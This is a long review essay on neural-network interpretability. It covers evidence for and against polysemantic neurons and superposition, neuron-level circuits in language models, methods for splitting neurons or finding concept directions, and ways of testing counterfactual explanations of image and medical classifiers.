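In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how often channels in ResNet-50 have multiple meanings. They took the 50 image patches that most excited each channel and divided them into two to five clusters. Their index is high when the clusters are well separated, match different class labels and get clearly different names from an image–text model. Later layers scored higher than earlier ones. Pasting in a patch that matched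 one of a channel's clusters also raised the channel's activation more than pasting in control patches, so the clusters contain things that excite the channel.

I would not put much weight on the index itself. To check that the clusters aren't accidental, Gupta and Kumar compare them with clusters in randomly rotated copies of the same data, but rotation preserves every distance, so accidental clusters would appear in the rotated copies too. The index can also treat dog faces and dog legs as different meanings, which is not what most people mean when they call a neuron polysemantic.

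*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components of the activations in AlexNet, an older classifier, gave more complete and interpretable explanations than single neurons did. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that single neurons were more important than random directions, because principal components are far from random.

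### The argument that the evidence was misread

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that he and much of the field drew the wrong conclusion from InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he attributes the illegible neurons to faults in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak tools made the problem look worse.

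Researchers first studying InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained versions with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, and the rest of the network was broadly interpretable too.

That percentage is a judgement, reached after many months of looking at neurons and circuits, and it depends on what counts as easy to interpret. Cammarata has put the network online for others to browse. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a "working hypothesis".

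Besides the percentage, Cammarata has evidence from networks of different sizes. If superposition were the cause, a smaller network should fit more unrelated things into each neuron. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the most persuasive part of his case because the two explanations predict different results.

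Cammarata also revisits the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. There, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover the car from the combination. He says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata thinks the seemingly arbitrary mixture of meanings in a neuron is mostly the result of *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron gains related meanings as it develops. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its triggers unrelated. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, he found that they had also gained related meanings.

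I find this plausible, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so the idea is hard to refute without a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a neighbouring meaning. The 99% figure would be more convincing if raters who didn't know which network a neuron came from had judged both the old and the new versions. Results from one family of image classifiers also can't show that superposition is rare elsewhere, since the toy networks needed it only when features were numerous and sparse.

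### What makes a neuron fire and what it contributes

So far, "meaning" has referred to the inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron also affects the network's later computation, and this effect can be simpler than the set of inputs that activate the neuron.

Suppose a classifier has three classes: cat, car and boat. One polysemantic neuron equals 2 for both cats and cars, and adds its value to both the cat and car logits. A fur neuron equals 2 for cats, which adds 2 to the cat logit and subtracts 2 from the car logit. A wheel neuron does the reverse for cars. The boat logit is always 1. A cat picture then gets 4 for cat, 0 for car and 1 for boat. Without the polysemantic neuron, it gets 2, −2 and 1. Cat's lead over car is 4 either way, but its lead over boat falls from 3 to 1. So the polysemantic neuron responds to two unrelated classes but has the same effect for both, which is to raise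 the cat and car logits relative to boat. The fur and wheel neurons determine which of the two scores higher.

Language models make this effect easier to isolate. In each layer, a block of neurons adds to a running total that later layers read:

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + \sum_i a_i w_i$$

The activation $a_i$ depends on the text, but the vector $w_i$ is fixed, so a neuron can only add different amounts of $w_i$, or subtract it when $a_i$ is negative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how these contributions affect a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

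One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of passages that activate it would mix computer security with the Bible, and an automated description based on its activations doesn't mention John. Whether the neuron has a single meaning depends on whether we define meaning by the text that activates it or by the word it promotes. The 1% figure concerns the words neurons promote, so it doesn't refute the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

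The choice of where to measure a neuron matters for another reason. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb, such as "are" after "the parents". They kept the chosen neurons, replaced all the others with their means, and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

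where $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, measured with only the chosen neurons ($C$), with none of them ($\varnothing$) or with the whole model ($M$). If these differences are 3.8, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons gave a score close to 1, and removing those same neurons had nearly the effect of removing all of them.

Earlier work had compared learned features with the block's summed output, whose axes aren't special. Measuring the activations before that sum made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of selecting neurons made them as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require finding the capital of a city's state. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps and could change the answer by adjusting them. A small circuit is easier to study,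 but its size doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address meaning more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They group the occasions on which a neuron fires by which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. One example is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare second group for "tornado". They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

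They then tested short written descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text will rarely mention Colorado. Two other results are more impressive. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron, and text written using the descriptions could excite neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

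Cammarata's own rough estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. This way of counting matters a good deal. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks sometimes stored two features as exact opposites, which is the simplest form of superposition. A neuron that was positive for cats and negative for cars would have two clean poles by Cammarata's count and still be storing two unrelated features. (In a classifier with ReLU neurons the problem doesn't arise, because they have no negative activations.)

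### Legible neurons and unexplained behaviour

The percentages also depend on the activation threshold. Cammarata notes that a neuron for the Titanic also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so lowering the threshold increases the number of meanings a neuron appears to have, though they are usually related. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations have most of the effect and are easiest to describe. It is therefore reasonable to concentrate on them, provided the combined effect of the weak ones is small.

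They tested this by removing the weakest 92.2% of activations, which increased the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in 23 models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear label, nobody could work out why the model produced a word by reading 286,000 labels.

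The model that Tigges and colleagues studied sends each token to a few specialised blocks, called experts, and to one shared block, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared block under the same rule, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other models of this type, expert neurons looked selective on the tokens the model sent them, but they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from the sorting, as in the snow and fur problem, except that here the model itself selects the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire paper.

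*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that a useful explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation's usefulness depends on which texts the researchers used. The post suggests trying nonsense, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Writing new text that activates a neuron more strongly than any known passage partly answers this objection, because it tests the description outside the original data. But it tests only whether the description can find strong activations, not whether it misses a second trigger.

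Practical tests have had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. Changing these neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In their study of how models recall facts, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

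The gap is smaller for image classifiers, but it remains. Even if all 2,048 neurons in a layer were perfectly labelled, the labels wouldn't show which of the neurons' contributions to a decision could change it.

### Splitting a neuron without changing the prediction

If some neurons do have several meanings, one remedy is to replace them with learned features, but a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original activations. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, instead divide a neuron into subunits whose values add up exactly to the original. The method doesn't need labels or a second trained network:

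1. Find the image regions that excite the neuron most.
2. For each region, multiply every input to the neuron by its weight, which shows how much each earlier neuron contributed.
3. Cluster the regions by their patterns of contribution. A region with a dog and one with a violin may excite the neuron equally, but through different earlier neurons.
4. Create one subunit per cluster. If an input matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, share its weight among those subunits only. Otherwise, divide it equally among all of them.

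For example, suppose a neuron has inputs for whiskers, fur, headlights and brightness, with weights 2, 1, 3 and 0.5. The cat subunit gets weights 2, 1, 0 and 0.25, and the car subunit gets 0, 0, 3 and 0.25. A bright picture of a cat, with inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1, gives the original neuron a value of 3.5. It gives the cat subunit 3.25 and the car subunit 0.25, which add up to the same 3.5.

Bağcı and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2 and compared it with other methods. In the table, coherence measures how similar a unit's top images are. The description score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all the images, including those that activate it only weakly. The last column gives the share of variation in the original activations that a method reproduces.

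| Units | Coherence | Description score | Classification accuracy | Activations reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

A panel of three vision–language models ranked DUNE's units second for coherence, behind those from a matrix-factorisation method whose accuracy was only 78.3%.

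The evidence that DUNE has divided the neurons in the right places comes from the coherence and description scores, which rose a lot but leave plenty unexplained. The 100% figure isn't evidence of this, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, would reproduce the activations perfectly.

The intervention experiment used a model that writes captions, not a classifier. To remove the mention of a cake from a caption, Bağcı and colleagues asked the model whether the picture contained a cake, found the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes", and set them to negative values. At several rates of successful removal, this preserved more of the rest of the caption than changing whole neurons or sparse-autoencoder features did.

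Such edits can be more selective because a subunit responds to fewer pictures. In the toy example, switching off the whole neuron lowers its output by 3.5 for both a cat picture and a car picture, while switching off the cat subunit lowers it by 3.25 for the cat picture and only 0.25 for the car picture. But the later layers still receive only the sum of the subunits, so adding 1 to the cat subunit has the same effect on the prediction as adding 1 to the car subunit. DUNE therefore separates a neuron's triggers but doesn't change how mixed or simple its contribution to the prediction is.

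The method works on each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may duplicate one another. So far it covers linear layers and the simplest convolutions, but not attention.

### One direction to read a concept, another to change it

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for two directions per concept rather than a single neuron. The *decoding* direction detects where a concept is present in the image. Activations move along the *encoding* direction when more of the concept is present, so this is the direction to use for an intervention.

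To see why they can differ, suppose a patch's activations are

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept, $s$ is its encoding direction, and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. Let $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. A patch with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$ has activations (5, 3). The first neuron's value of 5 mixes the concept with the unrelated variation. To recover $\alpha$, we need a decoding direction $w$ that ignores $d$ and gives 1 for $s$. That direction is $(1, -1)$, and it gives $5 - 3 = 2$.

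To add one unit of the concept, we should move along $s$, to (6, 3). Moving along $w$ leads to (6, 2), where $\alpha$ is 4 and $\beta$ is 2. The detector's reading goes up by 2, so the edit seems to have worked, but it has also changed something unrelated to the concept.

The method learns the decoding directions by clustering the activations of unlabelled images, and estimates the encoding directions from how activations vary with the concept detectors' outputs. It also uses the classifier's later layers. One part of the training objective pairs uncertain detector outputs with uncertain classifier predictions, which favours concepts that influence the classifier's output. To test that influence, Doumanoglou and colleagues move activations along an encoding direction, measure the change in a class's probability, and compare it with the effect of random directions.

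On artificial data with known directions, the method could recover the correct pairs. In real image classifiers, its concepts often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from principal component analysis and another standard factorisation. Interventions along the learned directions also produced counterfactual explanations and, in a toy setting, corrected a classifier's mistaken strategy.

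All this assumes that the supposedly unrelated variation is in fact unrelated. A standard formula estimates the encoding direction as the covariance between the activations and the detector's reading, divided by the reading's variance. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, it returns the correct direction, $(1, 0)$. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, it returns $(1.9, 0.9)$, and an intervention meant to add grey hair would also add some wrinkles.

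## How can one tell whether such an explanation is right?

A generator can make an explanation misleading by leaving out cues it can't reproduce. It can also introduce correlated changes that the classifier never used, such as adding wrinkles when it turns hair grey.

Suppose a dark mole raises a skin classifier's logit for melanoma by 2, and a ruler in the photograph raises it by 3. If the generator blurs rulers away, only the darkness seems to matter, and the classifier looks better than it is. Another generator might draw rulers well but have learned from photographs in which rulers mostly lie on hairless skin. Adding a ruler would then also remove the hair, and a viewer might attribute the change in the logit to the hair, which has no effect on it.

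The training objective can encourage this second error. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five skin classifiers with a GAN that edits a photograph until the classifier gives a requested output. In the original version of their method, the discriminator compares each edited picture only with real pictures that got the same output. If benign photographs tend to show more hair, this discriminator can more easily identify a hairless "benign" picture as edited, so the generator learns to add hair whether or not the classifier uses it. DeGrave and colleagues removed that incentive by comparing edited pictures with all the real ones. A generator trained on correlated data can still change two attributes together, so they go too far when they conclude from this change that every attribute that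 differs between their edited pictures matters to the classifier. They concede that their generator may mix skin tone with lighting.

### Start with unedited images

The easiest test is to pass unedited images through the encoder and generator and run the classifier on the results. If its outputs differ from those for the original images, the generator has lost something the classifier uses or added a distortion that affects the classifier.

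Accuracy can barely change even when the generator loses details the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 photographs benign, all correctly, and 50 malignant, of which 30 really are. Its accuracy is 98%. If the generator smooths away the detail behind every "malignant" label, the classifier will call all 1,000 re-encoded images benign. Its accuracy drops only to 97%, because 20 corrected false alarms partly offset the 30 new errors, but the generator can no longer be used to explain any malignant prediction. It is better to compare the classifier's outputs on the original and re-encoded images, separately for each class.

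A good result is weaker evidence when training has rewarded it. StylEx's classifier loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and reconstructed images, and a generator could in principle satisfy it with a faint pattern instead of a recognisable lesion. The test also doesn't adjust any units, so it can't detect correlated changes that appear only when a unit is adjusted.

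### Compare with changes that shouldn't matter

Almost any edit will change some predictions. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) measured how many, using pictures of two abstract animals called Peeky and Stretchy. A program draws the pictures, so the researchers could change one attribute and keep the rest fixed. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs. The researchers also made colour informative when the leg position was ambiguous, and made block shape vary with leg position without adding information about the class. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

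| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the logit's change that a straight-line relationship with the attribute's change explains. Judging by flips alone, block shape hardly differs from bending. But changing the shape pushes the logit in a fairly consistent direction, while bending the body pushes it up in some pictures and down in others. (A classifier that responded equally to bending in either direction could also have an $R^2$ near zero, so one needs both columns.)

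With a learned generator, the equivalent control is to shift random units, or random directions in the latent code, until the picture changes about as much as it does with the chosen unit. If the changes differ in size, the chosen unit may seem more important to the classifier merely because it alters more of the picture.

### Retrain with a new seed

A cue that disappears when the generator is retrained from different random weights probably came from the generator. DeGrave and colleagues retrained generators independently and found that the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant pictures. This check is slow, since each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor. It also can't detect an error that every run learns from the same correlated photographs.

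An explanation of one classifier can be correct and still fail on a retrained one, because two classifiers with equal accuracy may use different cues. For a fairer comparison, one can train the second network to copy the first one's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Such a copy is useful for detecting adversarial changes, which can pass as explanations because they flip the label while barely changing the picture.

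For example, suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives each pixel a stray weight of +0.02 or −0.02 in addition to the cues it has learned. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the logit by $10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 = 2$, which can take a probability from 0.27 to 0.73, although nobody would see the difference. In a second network with the same learned cues but unrelated stray weights, the effects of these pixel changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.02. By contrast, greying the hair would affect both networks if both had learned to use grey hair.

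A generator can learn during training to change the predicted class by adding imperceptible noise. This happened when Chowdhury and colleagues used an ordinary penalty on pixel distance from the original image. They replaced it with a penalty that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's features.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) used the second network to compute a score. Among the images whose label changed, the score is the share whose label also changes in a copy distilled from a new seed. The table shows their results for a smile classifier trained on faces with a copyright tag that correlates with smiling. ACE and FastDiME are diffusion methods related to DiME, and SCE is their own method. The last column is the product of the other two.

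| Method | Label changed | Of those, also changed in the copy | Changed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% |

DiME looks nearly as good as SCE if judged only by how often it changes the label, but most of its changes depend on details of one particular network.

SCE avoids many such changes by searching with a smoother, distilled copy of the classifier and stopping only when the original classifier's prediction has changed. This may give it an advantage in the test, which also uses a distilled copy. SCE also doesn't lead in every case. Only 63.9% of its label changes carried over when the classifier was a vision transformer, and ACE did better on faces without the tag, with 98.0% against SCE's 92.6%.

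A change that fails the test still affected the original classifier, which matters to someone worried about attacks, but it doesn't explain well how the classifier handles ordinary photographs. Passing doesn't prove that a change is meaningful, because some adversarial changes work on several networks.

### Plant a bias and look for it

For most classifiers, nobody knows the right explanation. An experimenter can create a known answer by adding a false cue to the training images, but must check that the classifier has learned the cue. Goyal and colleagues' bar classifier, for example, used colour only when the bias was extreme. In Gat and colleagues' test with skewed smile data, the image-generating network may have learned the bias rather than the classifier.

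Bender, Herrmann and colleagues tested explanation methods on a dataset of plain squares on plain backgrounds. The brightness of the square determines the class, but the background's brightness correlates with it and covers more pixels, and the classifier learned to use the background. A correct explanation should therefore change the background. DiME changed the label of 31.9% of the images, but its score for altering the background was 0. ACE changed only 3.4% of the labels. SCE changed all of them, nearly always by altering the background. Without the smoother copy of the classifier, SCE changed 2.0%.

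A single counterfactual image per photograph can also miss a second cue that the classifier uses. SCE prevents each new search from repeating the changes of earlier ones. For a classifier of blond hair, this produced some images with a different hair colour and others with altered male or female features. The altered features reveal a shortcut that a single image with darker hair would have missed.

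Success with a copyright tag is encouraging, but a tag always sits in the same corner and is easy to draw, so a method could find it every time and still miss a slight difference in tissue texture.

### Change the attribute in real photographs

If the explanation names an attribute, the most direct test is to change that attribute in real images, without using the generator, and run the classifier again. Collecting real images that differ in the attribute is easier but gives weaker evidence, because they will usually differ in other ways too.

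DeGrave and colleagues did this for one of their findings. They had made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph and shown the pairs to two dermatologists in random order, without saying which version was which. The dermatologists discarded pictures with visible flaws and described the differences in the rest. For each of the five classifiers, the dermatologists assessed edits of 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, and of 92 ordinary clinical photographs.

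Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It usually moved the prediction toward malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to attributes that dermatologists use less or not at all, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and an overall pink tint.

A program can change the tint of a photograph without redrawing anything, so DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of 20,260 real images. As with the generated pictures, one classifier, DeepDerm, rated pinker images as more benign, while another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant. This is strong evidence that tint affects these classifiers, so a different camera or lamp could change a diagnosis.

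The sizes of the effects didn't match in the same way. The dermatologists noticed a difference in pinkness most often for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most, lowering its output by 0.17. How often an attribute appears in the edited pictures is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the classifier depends on it, since the frequency also depends on what the generator can easily change and what dermatologists notice.

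Other findings are less certain. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions, most prominently for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The cause could be skin tone, lighting or camera settings, and one can't tell which from the generated pictures. No reliable tool existed for adding or removing most other attributes, such as an irregular pigment network, without altering something else.

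### Medical findings that are still hypotheses

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023; journal version 2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest x-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers looked at the strongest style coordinates and proposed reasons for their effects.

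Several coordinates matched signs doctors already know. Spokes of cloudiness in the lens raised the prediction of cataract, an enlarged heart raised the prediction of an abnormal x-ray, and widened retinal veins raised the prediction that someone smoked. These matches act as positive controls because they show that the method can find cues we would expect a good classifier to use.

The coordinate that thickened the eyeliner also raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. The panel attributes this to low haemoglobin being common among women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. This is plausible, since the same coordinate raised the prediction that the patient was female. But the generator may have added eyeliner only because it usually accompanies a prediction of low haemoglobin, as with the pacemaker in the chest x-ray. Photographing the same eyes with and without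 eyeliner would settle whether the classifier responds to it.

The panel could explain some results only after the fact. In one x-ray task, the classifier predicted the patient's recorded race, and a higher collarbone lowered its score for "Black". Collarbones appear higher in x-rays taken at a hospital bedside. Because Black patients are hospitalised at higher rates, the panel expected them to have more bedside x-rays, and so expected the opposite effect. They then noted that White patients made up a larger share of the bedside x-rays in this dataset. Curvature of the spine, which they also considered, would again have led them to expect the opposite effect. They called for further investigation.

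Another coordinate linked paler eyelid margins with high long-term blood sugar. The panel suggested that diabetes might affect oil glands in the eyelid, but the study didn't test this. Confirming it would take one experiment to show that the classifier responds to pale margins and another to show that diabetes causes them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues say that their method wasn't designed to establish causes. Even the effect of x-ray exposure is unclear, because their abstract links "abnormal" predictions to underexposed images while their results section links them to overexposed ones.

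Expert approval of the pictures doesn't close these gaps. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) reports that specialists found its edited retinal images realistic, but a lesion may look convincing more because of the diffusion model than because of the classifier.

### Do people understand the classifier better?

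A correct explanation can still mislead people. Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people for their main study and analysed the answers of 192. After training videos, each participant used one kind of explanation to decide whether each of five attributes was relevant to the animal classifier. Guessing would be right half the time.

One group saw counterfactual images, another saw regions highlighted for automatically discovered concepts, and a third saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's output.

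| Explanation | Participants | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Highlighted concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between counterfactual images and the grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactual images did help people discover the colour bias, which is hard to see in a grid because animals of both kinds come in every colour. But they made people worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant.

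The classifier in this study was an invertible network, so it could turn altered features back into an image without a separate generator. Nothing could be lost in re-encoding, yet participants still drew wrong conclusions. To find out why, Sixt and colleagues trained another network on unbiased images to measure the attributes. Along a typical series of counterfactual images, leg position changed by 0.662 and the background by 0.045. Of the 21 participants who mentioned seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it was relevant. A measuring network like this one is a useful check on any generator if unbiased images are available to train it.

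The concept group did worse than guessing. Many of them expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. Highlighting an animal also doesn't show whether its colour, shape or posture mattered.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand what a generator's units do. Participants moved sliders, one per unit, until the generated picture matched a target. Those who understood the units could move each slider in the right direction right away, while the others had to use trial and error.

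In the first large study, 90 people worked with simple shapes or curves, and a third of them did the slider task. For shapes, they completed 75% of the problems when each unit controlled one true factor, 51% with a VAE and 15% with a plain autoencoder. For curves, the figures were 83%, 63% and 34%. A second study gave 105 people handwritten digits. With five units, they completed 38% of the problems using a plain autoencoder and 73% using a model with a separate control for the digit, learned from labels.

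Ross and colleagues also tried an easier test, in which people looked at examples of one unit changing and judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. The test didn't reliably separate good generators from bad ones. On the curves, for one way of showing the examples, people scored 81% with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they were matching pictures without trying to understand the units. The matching test for StylEx's coordinates may have a similar weakness, though people in that test could also describe what they saw.

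Neither the sliders nor the matching test involved a classifier, so someone could learn exactly what each unit produces in an image and still not know which units affect a prediction.

### Use the explanation to repair the classifier

If a classifier relies on a copyright tag, then teaching it to ignore the tag should make it more accurate on faces where the tag is misleading. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this with the pictures that SCE produces. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reacting to its questioner.) The method repeats four steps:

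1. Edit each training image until the classifier changes its label.
2. Have a teacher judge whether the feature that should define the class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training data under its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

For example, if removing the tag makes the classifier label a smiling face "not smiling", the teacher sees that the smile is still there. The picture then becomes a training example of a smile without a tag.

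The measure is the average accuracy over four groups: each class with and without the tag that serves as a false cue. A classifier that used only the tag would be right in two groups and wrong in the other two, so its average would be 50%.

| Images | False cue | Before repair | After repair | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
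| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Lymph node tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Rat ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The follicles are the most realistic case, because growing follicles are larger on average, but biologists classify them by the layers of cells around the egg. SCE's pictures changed the follicle's size before the repair and the inner cells afterwards. Both the pictures and the accuracy therefore indicate that the classifier had relied on size and did so less after the repair.

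The improvement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than the table suggests. In most experiments the teacher was another network trained on data without the false correlation, so it could pass on knowledge unrelated to the suspected cue. Accuracy also rose when the training data contained no false correlation, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues attribute part of the gain to other, unknown cues. People acted as teachers only for the squares, and they also improved the classifier.

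A repair can also succeed when some of the explanations are poor. Repairing with ACE raised accuracy on the smiling faces to 79.4%, compared with 79.6% for SCE, although only about half of ACE's label changes on such faces had carried over to a second network in the earlier test. On the squares and the tissue, ACE brought no improvement.

In a control experiment, a teacher accepted and rejected pictures at random, and the accuracy of the classifier for squares fell to chance. This shows that the teacher's judgements matter, but random labels would damage almost any classifier. A more informative control would have the original teacher label edited images in which the suspected cue stays fixed. If those images repaired the classifier just as well, the improvement would not be evidence that the cue had been the problem.
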